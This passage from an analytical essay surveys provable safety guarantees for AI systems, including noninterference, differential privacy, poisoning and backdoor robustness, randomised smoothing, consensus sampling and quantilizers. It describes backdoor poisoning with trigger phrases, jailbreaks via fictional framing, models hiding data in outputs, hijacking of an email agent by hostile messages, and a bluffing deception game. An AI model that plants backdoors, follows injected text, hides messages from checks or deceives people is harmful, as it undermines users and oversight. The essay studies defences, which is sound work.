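Secure multi-execution applies the same idea to noninterference in general. As *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021) explains, the method runs a program twice, once with only the public input and once with both the public and the private input. It takes the public output from the first run and the private output from the second. The public output can't depend on the private input, because the first run never received it. A program that already satisfied noninterference still produces the same results. The method doesn't require the program's source code, but it does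 require extra computation, which grows with the number of separate runs. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) proves that this overhead is unavoidable for any method that guarantees security, preserves the behaviour of every compliant program and treats the program as a black box.

Not every goal can be guaranteed by construction. Großmann also discusses building alignment in "by construction", meaning training a model on people's preferences or on written principles. This training adjusts the weights until the model scores well on a finite set of examples. No step limits what the model may write in response to a new prompt, so the training provides no basis for a proof of alignment. The clipping step in DP-SGD, by contrast, limits the size of every gradient, including those from examples that nobody anticipated.

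Melo and colleagues propose a construction for guarantees about content, in which a program called a judge accepts or rejects each of a model's outputs. The system replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. If the model and the judge always stop, every output of the combined system satisfies the judge. They concede that the main difficulty is writing the judge. Differential privacy and noninterference avoid this difficulty because noise and labels don't require anyone to decide whether an output is good.

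Somebody still has to check W, and experts have made mistakes. Gaboardi and colleagues mention several wrong published versions of the sparse vector technique, a method for finding which of many statistics exceed a threshold. Bun and colleagues cite a proof that the obvious way of generating Laplace noise on a computer isn't private, because computers round numbers. But checking one small program designed to be checkable is far easier than checking any program anyone might submit. Barthe and colleagues built a tool that decides differential privacy exactly for a restricted class of programs. It confirmed correct versions of the sparse vector technique and found concrete counterexamples for faulty ones. In that class, random real numbers may determine which branch a program takes but can't become part of its output. DP-SGD falls outside this class because it adds noise directly to the weights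 it returns, so developers have to rely on the general mathematical proof and careful programming.

### What the approved programs leave out

Pérez-Acle describes exactly when a gatekeeper can succeed. Let P be the set of programs that comply with a rule, and O the programs in P that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, for example because people need them. The gatekeeper needs a set A of approved programs such that

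O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A must contain every program in O, the set the gatekeeper has to allow, and no program that breaks the rule. If some algorithm can always decide whether a program is in A, the gatekeeper can meet both requirements without error. A may include or exclude compliant programs outside O. If O were all of P, the set of compliant programs, the gatekeeper would again need an exact checker, and no such checker exists for confidentiality.

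Such a set A can be all programs that consist of DP-SGD around some network, or all agents whose requests reach their tools only through the enforcing software. Pérez-Acle's example is the component of the Linux operating system that accepts an extension only if it can prove the extension is safe.

A always omits some compliant program. Consider a program that searches for a proof that the gatekeeper has approved it, performs the forbidden operation if it finds one, and otherwise does nothing visible. A sound gatekeeper can't approve this program, so the program never finds a proof and never performs the forbidden operation. It is therefore compliant, but the gatekeeper leaves it out. It is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own procedure. Leaving it out has no practical downside because nobody needs it.

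A crude choice of A can lose much more. Pérez-Acle tested one on model machines small enough to give exact answers. There are 2,744 machines with three internal states, of which 1,452 satisfy confidentiality, and more than five million machines with five states. The simplest safe rule approves only machines that can never publish anything. It admits 35.3% of the compliant three-state machines, but only 10.9% of the compliant five-state machines. The share falls because a larger machine has more places where it might publish something, and the rule rejects it even if what it publishes is unrelated to the secret. For the forbidden operation, the corresponding rule approves only machines that don't contain the operation, and its share falls from 71.9% to 47.3%.

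The loss in these figures comes entirely from the crudeness of the rule, not from undecidability, because an exact method exists for such small machines, as Pérez-Acle points out. The figures show that a sound rule can become less useful as systems grow, and that better rules are worth looking for. One such improvement was to hide a stranger's email in a variable instead of blocking the agent once it had read the email. The figures don't predict what an agent would lose, because most of the machines have no purpose.

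Better rules can't make the checker accept every useful system, because some useful systems are not in P. An agent that pays whatever bill it finds in a file violates noninterference, so even a perfect checker would reject it. For such tasks, developers must either give up the strict property, through an endorsement or an approval, or give up the task.

### A guarantee for the system or for the model

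A critic may object to premise 3 on the grounds that neither proof is about the model itself. The information-flow proof is about the software around the model, and the differential privacy proof is about the program that trained it.

This is correct for the email agent. The proof holds whatever the model writes, so it provides no assurance about the model itself. If someone downloads the same weights and connects them to a mailbox without the enforcing software, the guarantee no longer holds.

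Differential privacy is more securely attached to the model, because it survives post-processing. But whether a file of weights has the guarantee depends on how the weights were trained. Suppose two companies produced identical weights, one with DP-SGD and the other with ordinary training. Every attack would work equally well on both files, but only the first company could state an ε. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that the trainer, who is usually the provider, has to implement the protection. A customer who receives only the weights must therefore trust the provider's account of the training. Gilbert and McMillan's result implies that tests couldn't replace this trust, even if the provider let the customer repeat the training as many times as is feasible.

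However, harm to people comes from whole systems, and it matters little to a patient whether the protection is in the weights, the training program or the software. The main research programme for provably safe AI also attaches its guarantees to the whole system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not specify how developers should produce the core AI, and it allows a proof about the AI's output even if the AI itself remains impossible to interpret.

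The objection does narrow the conclusion. The counterexample refutes a general claim about systems that train or run large models, but it does not refute the claim that nobody can certify how an arbitrary finished model will behave, which Agarwal's trade-off supports.

### Systems that satisfy the guarantee by doing nothing

Another objection is that the guarantees are too easy to satisfy, since a system that ignores its inputs satisfies them. If such systems count, the general claim is false for a trivial reason.

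A program that never does anything visible also satisfies most prohibitions, because it never performs a forbidden operation. Only one of Pérez-Acle's three rules, the duty to answer every request, excludes such a program. So the objection isn't limited to influence properties, but it does show that a proof of security needs to come with a statement about usefulness.

Hamlen and colleagues include a condition of this kind in their definition. A rewriter must make every program comply, and if a program already complied, the rewritten version must behave equivalently. A rewriter that makes every program output nothing fails the second condition, while secure multi-execution meets it. The methods developers use on large models don't meet it, because cautious labels block replies that the hostile text didn't influence, and DP-SGD adds noise whether or not the training would have leaked anything.

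The evidence that these methods are useful is experimental. Tests of VaultGemma and FIDES show that the guarantees don't hold merely because the systems do nothing, but nobody has proved that VaultGemma answers well or that FIDES finishes its tasks. The counterexample therefore combines a worst-case proof of protection with an average-case measurement of usefulness. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that no open-ended system has worst-case proofs of both safety and usefulness.

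### Whether influence counts as safety

The most damaging objection is to premise 2. People who ask whether an AI is safe usually want to know whether it will hurt anyone, and a limit on how much one input affects an output doesn't answer that. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, observes that older models had narrow tasks, for which researchers could define a successful attack precisely. For language models, researchers rely on general definitions of safety, such as that a model should not produce outputs that can "harm others".

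A model that recites a patient's notes harms the patient, and an agent that a stranger tricks into forwarding payroll records harms the company and its employees. Most people would call both safety failures. The guarantees rule out specific ways these harms can happen, even against adversaries that no one has tested.

These guarantees don't rule out the harms themselves. Even within privacy, people often want something other than what the theorem provides. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that language models trained to the same differential-privacy guarantee differed in how much they revealed of a small set of secrets. The test averaged over the secrets, while the guarantee is about the worst case, but looking at the worst secret instead didn't explain the mismatch. The paper's explanation is that the tests measure memorisation, whereas differential privacy promises to prevent re-identification.

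The guarantees leave a much wider gap outside privacy and hijacking. In an example from Großmann, a small group of hackers faces an unfamiliar computer system that would normally make them give up. An AI explains the system's design, interprets its logs and adapts some existing code. Each answer is acceptable on its own, but together they make the attack possible. Neither guarantee applies, because the request comes from the user and the knowledge comes from thousands of public sources.

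Großmann also argues that alignment does not compose, since individually aligned agents can do harm as a group. The influence properties do better here, because differential privacy does compose, with the guarantee weakening by a known amount. However, the guarantee for the combined system still only limits influence.

If "safety property" means a property defined in terms of harm, then premise 2 is false and the counterexample fails. Defenders of the general claim can choose that meaning, but they then need a different argument, because Rice's theorem doesn't depend on whether a property involves harm. It applies to noninterference for the same reason that it applies to "never helps a hacker", and developers have proved noninterference for systems that contain a language model. So undecidability alone can't prevent a proof about helping hackers. The obstacle must be something specific to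 that property, such as the lack of any W that would enforce it without first judging what an answer means and what its reader will do with it.

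## Other safety properties that bound influence

Comparing two runs of a program doesn't require anyone to judge what an answer means. Researchers have used such comparisons to limit the effects of poisoned training data, altered images and untrustworthy models, among other things. Their guarantees share a common form. Someone chooses which changes to an input to allow, compares the distribution of outputs before and after the change, and proves a limit on the distance between the two:

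D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ b for every input x and every allowed change from x to x′.

Here M is the procedure, D is the distance and b is the limit. In some cases, a trusted reference replaces the second run.

### Properties of sets of runs

Noninterference cannot be checked one run at a time, unlike a rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file". In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) therefore model a system as the set of all its runs and define a hyperproperty as a set of such sets. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the system's set of runs is a member of it.

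The difference matters when developers modify a system. Suppose a specification lets a program output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A programmer who makes the program always output the secret has only removed some of the permitted runs, so every rule about single runs that held before still holds. But the program now leaks the secret. Similarly, a filter that only removes outputs can create a leak if what it removes depends on the secret.

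Hyperproperties include much more than limits on influence. For example, a limit on the average response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, and so is any rule that each run must satisfy on its own. The concept therefore classifies influence properties but does not explain why some are easier to prove than others.

For programs that make random choices, one has to compare how likely each output is as well as which outputs are possible. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) describes a program with two parts that take turns at random. One part counts down from a secret number and then writes 2 to a public variable, while the other writes 1 to it. If the secret is 0, the final value is 1 with probability 1/4. If the secret is 5, the countdown takes longer and the probability falls to 1/4,096. Both final values are possible for every secret, but someone who runs the program many times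 can learn about the secret from how often each occurs.

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's logic can express both noninterference and differential privacy. They give an algorithm that checks formulas in the logic in time polynomial in the system's number of states. A large language model has far too many states for this algorithm.

### One distance for both guarantees

A single family of distances covers noninterference and differential privacy. For two output distributions P and Q and a number α of at least 1, the hockey-stick divergence is

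H_α(P, Q) = Σ max(P(y) − α × Q(y), 0),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It equals the largest amount by which the probability of any event under P exceeds α times its probability under Q. Noninterference requires H_1 = 0, so the two distributions must be identical. Differential privacy requires H_α ≤ δ with α = e^ε, in both directions.

In the coin-flipping survey, a person says "yes" with probability 3/4 if the true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. For these two distributions, H_1 is 1/2, so the survey violates noninterference. But H_3 is 0, so the survey satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3.

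If H_α(P, Q) ≤ δ, then for every set U of outputs

P(U) ≤ α × Q(U) + δ.

Nobody has to specify U in advance. If a bad outcome is rare in run Q, it stays fairly rare in run P, however "bad" is defined. A limit on influence can therefore reduce harm without a definition of harm, but only if the harm is already rare in one of the two runs.

### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training data to change how the model behaves. Differential privacy limits this as well, because it limits the effect of every record, including malicious ones. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, assume an attacker who knows all the training data and the training method, but not the random numbers. Let J be the expected distance between the trained model and the attacker's target, on any scale that doesn't go below zero. If training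 is differentially private with δ = 0, an attacker who changes k records can't reduce J below

e^(−kε) × J(clean data).

This is group privacy applied to an average. To reduce J by a factor of 100, the attacker has to change at least ln(100)/ε records, which is 47 records at ε = 0.1 but only three at ε = 2. If δ is positive and k is large enough, the bound no longer rules out the attacker reaching the target exactly. Ma and colleagues' attacks on small private models succeeded when they could poison enough records, but did less damage than the bound allows.

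The number of records matters because very few poisoned ones can be enough to compromise a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

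The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed when only 100 documents were used. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in one experiment.

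How many poisoned documents could a differential-privacy guarantee cover? Suppose clean training would produce a model with a certain backdoor one time in a million, and the developer wants to keep the probability below 1% under attack. The factor e^(kε) can then be at most 10,000, so k can be at most 9.2/ε. If the privacy unit is a document and δ is zero, the results are:

| ε per document | Most poisoned documents covered |
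|---|---|
| 0.01 | 921 |
| 0.1 | 92 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 |

Covering 250 documents would require ε of about 0.037, but VaultGemma has ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill about 410 sequences, and the generic bound for repeated sequences already guarantees nothing at 13. Souly and colleagues trained without differential privacy, so their results don't show that the attack would work on VaultGemma, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

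Larger datasets could help the defender. Where the approximate formula for DP-SGD holds, ε is roughly inversely proportional to dataset size for the same amount of noise in the average gradient. The number of documents an attacker needs seems to stay roughly constant as the dataset grows.

Voting can protect against changes to more records. In Deep Partition Aggregation, a method from 2020, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and returns the answer with the most votes. A poisoned record affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning answer leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, no change to k records can alter the result, so the distance between the outputs with and without the change is zero. For example, if 400 of 500 models vote for one answer and 100 for another, the lead of 300 protects the result against up to 149 poisoned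 records.

Long answers are harder to protect, because each token depends on the earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish stability, where an attacker can't change any token, from validity, where an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful text. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each, and had the copies vote. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a different valid tool. With 500 models voting, the guarantee can't exceed about 250 examples, because an attacker who controls half of the votes can win.

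The system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. When the system chooses the wrong tool, the guarantee can still apply to that choice. A response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, though running the copies in parallel would remove the delay. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. To cover pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain hundreds of separate models, each on a small fraction of the text.

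Free text was much harder to protect than tool calls. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 20 copies of another small model, OLMo-1B, on people's preferences between answers. With the best voting rule, they could guarantee that an average of eight tokens at the start of an answer would stay unchanged if one example was poisoned, but less than one token if nine were. The validity guarantee lasted longer, but it covers only the exact harmful text that someone has written down, not paraphrases. Voting did better in practice than the proofs guarantee. When an existing attack poisoned 10% of the preference data, voting reduced its highest success rate on this model from 48.9% to 5.7%. Ghitu and Wicker still list backdoors with triggers among the problems their guarantees leave open.

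### Altered inputs

Randomised smoothing protects a trained classifier against small changes to its input. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the input slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the original one.

The proof works like the one for differential privacy. Suppose the winning label has probability p for the original input, and the two distributions of noisy copies satisfy H_α ≤ δ. The label's probability for the altered input is then at least (p − δ)/α. With p = 0.9, α = 1.65 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.54, which is more than half, so the label still wins. The classifier can be any function, because post-processing can't increase the distance between the noisy inputs.

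For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the label can't change within a distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the distance is 1.16. They used this to certify 49% of test images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as both correctly labeled and safe from any change of length up to 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the figure to 71% by cleaning up the noisy images with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images.

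A change of length 0.5 is small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over these values, the change is about 0.0013 per value, a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. A certificate can also be wrong, because the software estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of this.

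A "small" change to a prompt is hard to define. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a request, while a hostile email can add hundreds of words. Information-flow control avoids this problem because its guarantee covers any change to an untrusted message.

A backdoor attacker typically plants a trigger in the training data and then adds it to a later input. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, cover both changes with a method very close to the common form. They set separate limits on how many training examples the attacker can alter, how much each can change and how much the later input can change. They then bound the distance for each source of noise and combine the bounds. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does something similar for DP-SGD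 followed by noise on the input. It also corrects an earlier published analysis of DP-SGD that ignored how the sensitivity grows with the number of poisoned records.

The second paper's experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs. Its method requires training many models to estimate how often they predict each label. This is manageable for a small classifier, but anyone is unlikely to train a model the size of VaultGemma hundreds of times to certify one answer.

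### Deleted training data

If a patient asks a clinic to delete her notes, the clinic may also have to remove their effect on a model. The surest way is to train the model again without them, but this is expensive. In 2020 Chuan Guo and colleagues defined certified removal, which allows a cheaper update if the result is statistically close to retraining. Let A be the training procedure and R the update that removes record x. For every set S of possible models, they require

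e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[R(A(D), D, x) ∈ S] / Pr[A(D without x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε.

The removal method works for linear classifiers, including some that use features from large pretrained networks. It updates the weights by estimating how far the removed record had moved them, and noise added during training hides the remaining error. The proof relies on the well-behaved error functions of linear models, so it doesn't extend to updating all the weights of a language model.

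A model trained with differential privacy (with δ = 0) already meets this definition for one record, even if the developer does nothing when a deletion request arrives. With k requests, the limit weakens to kε. VaultGemma is in a sense the largest demonstration, though its guarantee has a nonzero δ and treats a short sequence as the record. Someone who learns that the model's weights have not changed may reasonably not regard this as deletion.

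Exact removal is possible if the developer trains several models on separate parts of the data, as in the voting defence, and retrains only the model that saw the record. That model is unavailable during retraining, and an attacker could send enough deletion requests to take all the models offline. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin et al., 2024) describes a way to keep answering some questions. For each weight, a program calculates an interval that must contain the weight's value after training on any version of the data with up to k records missing. It updates the intervals at every training step, allowing for the most damaging choice of missing records. If every combination of weight values within the final intervals gives the same answer to a question, the old model can safely answer it before retraining finishes.

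Wicker and colleagues tested their intervals on financial records, medical images and text, mainly as a way to reduce the noise in private predictions. Calculating the exact effect of every possible deletion is infeasible, so the intervals are deliberately too wide, and the method can fail to certify an answer that wouldn't have changed.

Like differential privacy, these guarantees don't affect what the model learned from other records. Removing one document about making a poison doesn't remove the knowledge if a hundred others describe the same method.

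### Unseen data

A model generalises if it does about as well on new data as on its training data. A limit on how much any single training example can influence the model is enough to prove that it generalises.

Suppose the training examples and one new example come independently from the same source. Swap the new example with one of the training examples. Because they come from the same source, the error on a new example has the same average as the error on the removed example after the swap. The two training sets differ in only one record, so a limit on that record's influence also limits the gap between training error and new error. If training is differentially private under replacement of one record, and errors range from 0 to 1, then on average

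error on new data ≤ e^ε × error on training data + δ.

With a training error of 2% and ε = 1, the expected error on new data is at most about 5.4%. In 2002 Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff developed the same idea without randomness. They call a training procedure stable if replacing one example never changes the error on any example by more than β. The average gap between training error and error on new data is then at most β.

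The results for the largest models limit the influence of the training data as a whole. A model that can be compressed into a short file can have absorbed only limited information from its training data. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this fact to prove meaningful limits on the next-token error of compressed models as large as Llama 2 70B.

These limits bound the average error on new data from the same source as the training data. An attacker's prompt is not a random sample from that source, so a model can generalise provably well and still fail on every prompt an attacker writes. A low error also means only that the model predicts its source accurately, including any false claims the source contains.

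### Similar people

In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues applied the common form to fairness. A decision procedure M is individually fair if, for any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. If two loan applicants are at a distance of 0.05, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. If they differ only in their names, d can be zero, and the requirement becomes noninterference. Differential privacy is also a special case, in which x and y are datasets, d is ε times the number of differing records and D is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio.

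Momchil Peychev and colleagues showed in 2022 that randomised smoothing can enforce this kind of fairness for classifiers of face photographs. They used a generative model to represent each face as a list of numbers, and treated faces as similar if they differed only along a direction representing a trait such as skin tone. Their certificates depend on which other features the generative model keeps the same when skin tone changes.

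It is difficult to choose d, the measure of how different two applicants are. People disagree, for example, about whether a gap in employment makes two applicants different. Even once d is chosen, the definition doesn't specify what a fair outcome would be, so a bank that refuses everyone satisfies it for any d.

### Staying close to a trusted reference

When there is no particular input to change, one can instead limit how far a new system departs from a reference system whose behaviour people are willing to accept. If the new system P is at most α times as likely as the reference Q to give any particular output, then P(U) ≤ α × Q(U) for any set U of bad outputs.

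For example, if the reference gives a bad output with probability one in a million and the allowed ratio is 100, the new system gives that output with probability at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000. This holds even if the new system was designed to cause harm.

The new system inherits any fault in the reference. If the reference gives bad outputs 1% of the time, a ratio of 100 allows the new system to give bad outputs every time. The ratio also limits good outputs. If the reference would write a brilliant proof once in a billion attempts, the new system with the same ratio can write it at most once in ten million.

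Training methods often penalise distance from a reference model, but they usually measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and reference probabilities over the new model's outputs. Bounding this average limits rare events much less than bounding the ratio for every output. A divergence of one bit allows a one-in-a-million outcome to rise to almost 7%, while a maximum ratio of 2, which is also one bit, allows only two in a million.

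**Near access-freeness.** Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed this property for copyright in 2023. For each protected work C, the reference is a model trained without C. In its strictest form, the property requires that for every prompt and every output y,

P(y) ≤ 2^k × (probability of y from the model trained without C).

One algorithm splits the training data into two halves, so that each work appears in only one, and trains a model on each half. It then builds a new model that gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. For any work, one of the two models never saw it and can serve as the reference. If the smaller probabilities add up to Z, the new model is at most 1/Z times as likely as the reference to produce any given output, or 4 times as likely when the two models overlap by a quarter. So if the reference would almost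 never write a page of a certain novel, the new model is unlikely to write it either.

Copies, long quotations and summaries of a popular novel may appear in both halves of the training data, in which case neither model is a clean reference. Repeated secrets cause the same problem for differential privacy. In 2025 Aloni Cohen proved that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable users to copy a work word for word. The property also does not cover text that a court might consider infringing for reasons other than access.

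**Consensus sampling.** Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend this algorithm to cases where some models may be malicious. Their main concern is harm that inspection can't detect, such as an image that secretly encodes a credit card number. Suppose a developer has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm works as follows:

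1. Pick one of the models at random and let it generate an output.
2. Ask all k models how likely they were to generate that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest answers divided by the average of all k answers.
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R failed rounds, give no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three models' probabilities for an output are 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, the algorithm accepts the output with probability 95%. If the probabilities are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.9, as they might be when the third model is hiding a message, it accepts the output with probability 0.5%.

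The chance of generating and accepting a given output in one round is exactly the average of its s lowest probabilities across the models, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. Over R rounds, the probability of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average probability of one under the s safest models, whatever the other models do. The same reasoning limits the information a malicious model can hide in one answer to log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 6.7 bits for R = 100. The leaked information adds up over repeated questions.

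Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a 20-digit number in every image. The algorithm produced no unsafe images in 30 attempts, whereas choosing a source at random would produce one a third of the time. It declined to answer 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and none with R = 4. This was an easy test, as they acknowledge, because the malicious source gave its own images a probability of one. The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so they agreed perfectly.

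Models from different developers may agree very little, because a long answer can be written in so many ways that two safe models can each give almost no probability to the other's text. The algorithm then nearly always declines to answer. Short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no, are more promising. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the resulting control over risk as partial and proposes a variant that tracks failed rounds to identify unsafe models.

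A more basic problem is that models can share a fault. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) work on many models. They expect the method to do better against backdoors, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models. But if all the developers train on the same web pages, the same 250 poisoned documents might be enough.

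Jessica Taylor proposed **quantilizers** in 2016 as an alternative to AI systems that always choose the action with the highest score. If a scoring mistake gives a strange or harmful action the highest score, such a system will choose it. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as what a person might do, ranks the actions by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so q = 1% gives the ratio of 100 in the example.

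Best-of-n sampling, a common technique for language models, has a similar guarantee. It generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score, so it can return a bad answer only if at least one of the n is bad. The probability of that is at most n times the probability that a single answer is bad. In 2021, the best version of OpenAI's WebGPT, a model with 175 billion weights that answered questions by searching the web, chose among 64 answers in this way. It was therefore at most 64 times as likely as the underlying model to return a bad answer, although OpenAI used the method to improve answers, not to provide a guarantee.

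The guarantee weakens quickly over a series of actions. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, each of which the reference takes 1% of the time, so the reference causes the disaster with probability one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 1% could take all three every time. To keep the disaster at most 100 times as likely as under the reference, it has to choose the whole plan at once, which requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

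The properties compare as follows, with δ left out where it only adds a small allowance:

| Property | Changed input or reference | Distance | Bound | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Secret or untrusted input | Any visible difference | 0 | Rules out tasks that depend on the input |
| Differential privacy | One training record | Probability ratio | e^ε | Weakens quickly for groups of records |
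| Poisoning resistance from differential privacy | k training records | Probability ratio | e^(kε) | Covers few records at the usual ε |
| Poisoning resistance from voting | k training records | Change in the winning answer | 0 if the lead is at least 2k + 1 | Needs many models, each with little data |
| Randomised smoothing | Small change to an input | Change in the winning label | 0 within σ × Φ⁻¹(p) | Covers only small changes |
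| Certified removal | Model retrained without the record | Probability ratio | e^ε | Other records may contain the same information |
| Generalisation | One training example | Average error | e^ε × training error | Assumes new data from the same source |
| Individual fairness | A similar person | Difference between decision probabilities | d(x, y) | Someone has to define similarity |
| Near access-freeness | Model trained without the work | Probability ratio | 2^k | Copies of the work can remain in the reference's data |
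| Consensus sampling | Average of the s safest models | Probability ratio | R | Safe models may rarely agree or may share a fault |
| Quantilizer | Trusted distribution over actions | Probability ratio | 1/q | Weakens quickly over a series of actions |

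## Safety properties that depend on what an output means

Limits on an input's influence can cover poisoned training data, altered images and copied novels. People also want an AI model to do what they intend, not to deceive them and not to help anyone commit mass murder, but none of these requirements specifies an input whose effect a developer could limit. It is worth trying to restate one of them in terms of such an input because, if this succeeds, a wrapper might enforce the requirement without judging what any answer means.

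### Helping with mass harm

If a programmer hard-coded a system to answer every prompt with the same correct instructions for making a nerve agent, the system would be extremely dangerous. It would still satisfy noninterference for every input and every observer, and differential privacy with ε = 0, because no input would change the reply.

This system's output is constant, so it meets every upper limit on influence, however strict. A bound on its distance from a trusted reference model would exclude it, but only because someone has already judged that the reference model rarely gives out weapons instructions.

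A subtler approach limits how much a request's wording affects the response. Models often refuse a plain request for help with a bomb but comply when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat the fictional frame as an irrelevant cue that shouldn't change the response. They let a model answer the plain request, then trained it to give the same answer when the request was wrapped in a jailbreak. On one test, this reduced the jailbreak success rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused substantially more harmless requests that looked dangerous.

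These results are empirical. Even a proof that wrapping a request never changes the model's answer would not show that the answer is safe, because a model that helps with the plain request would also help with the wrapped one. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make a model consistently unsafe, and they avoided this by training only on requests that the model already refused.

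Somebody also has to decide which prompts count as the same request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a change to a prompt's form that keeps its harmful intent. But someone planning a poisoning may pretend to be a novelist and write nearly the same prompt as a real novelist who wants a plausible poisoning scene. Deciding whether two prompts share an intent requires interpreting them, which is the judgement that the translation was supposed to avoid.

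### Honesty

Honesty has the opposite problem, because an honest answer must depend strongly on the facts. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a bridge is safe to cross. If a developer limited the effect of the bridge's condition on the answer to ε = 0.1, and the bridge were equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the assistant could be right at most

e^0.1 / (1 + e^0.1) = 52.5%

of the time, barely better than a coin flip.

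Noninterference can be a way to deceive. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a game between a defender, who is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an opponent who can't see which. The honest policy is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. The defender does better by always defending, because the opponent attacks only after a retreat. This bluff works because the defender's strength no longer influences what the opponent sees. Under the paper's definition, the defender intends to prevent the attack, because it would choose the honest policy if the opponent were certain not to attack under either policy.

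Requiring a minimum amount of influence doesn't solve the problem either. An assistant that always says the opposite of the truth depends on the bridge's condition as strongly as an honest one. For both, the hockey-stick divergence H₁ between the answers for a safe and an unsafe bridge is 1, the largest possible value, so telling the two assistants apart requires knowing what "yes" and "no" mean.

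The relevant input is what the model believes rather than the condition of the bridge, since an assistant that is sincerely mistaken isn't lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Nobody can label a belief somewhere in billions of weights as reliably as software can label an email by its sender.

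Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, looks easier to convert into an information-flow property. If a user adds "I like answer A" to a factual question, the answer should stay the same. Irpan and colleagues ran a small model on questions that contained such a hint, but replaced its internal signals with those from the same questions without the hint. The model then resisted the hint on 86% of questions, up from 49%.

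However, users also supply evidence. A good model should keep its answer when a user merely suggests a wrong one and asks whether it is sure, but correct any mistake when the user states a relevant fact. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares these two cases. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that reducing sycophancy without specifying how much weight the user's words deserve makes models less responsive to context in general. Pressure and evidence both come from the user, so a label based on the sender can't separate them.

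### Doing what the user intends

For an agent, the natural information-flow guarantee is a limit on the influence of everyone except the user. Labels give the email agent this guarantee. The agent can still misunderstand its user, and it can't do tasks such as paying whatever bill is in a file. Requiring a minimum level of influence from the user fails for the same reason as with honesty. An agent that reliably does the opposite of every request is also strongly influenced by the user's words.

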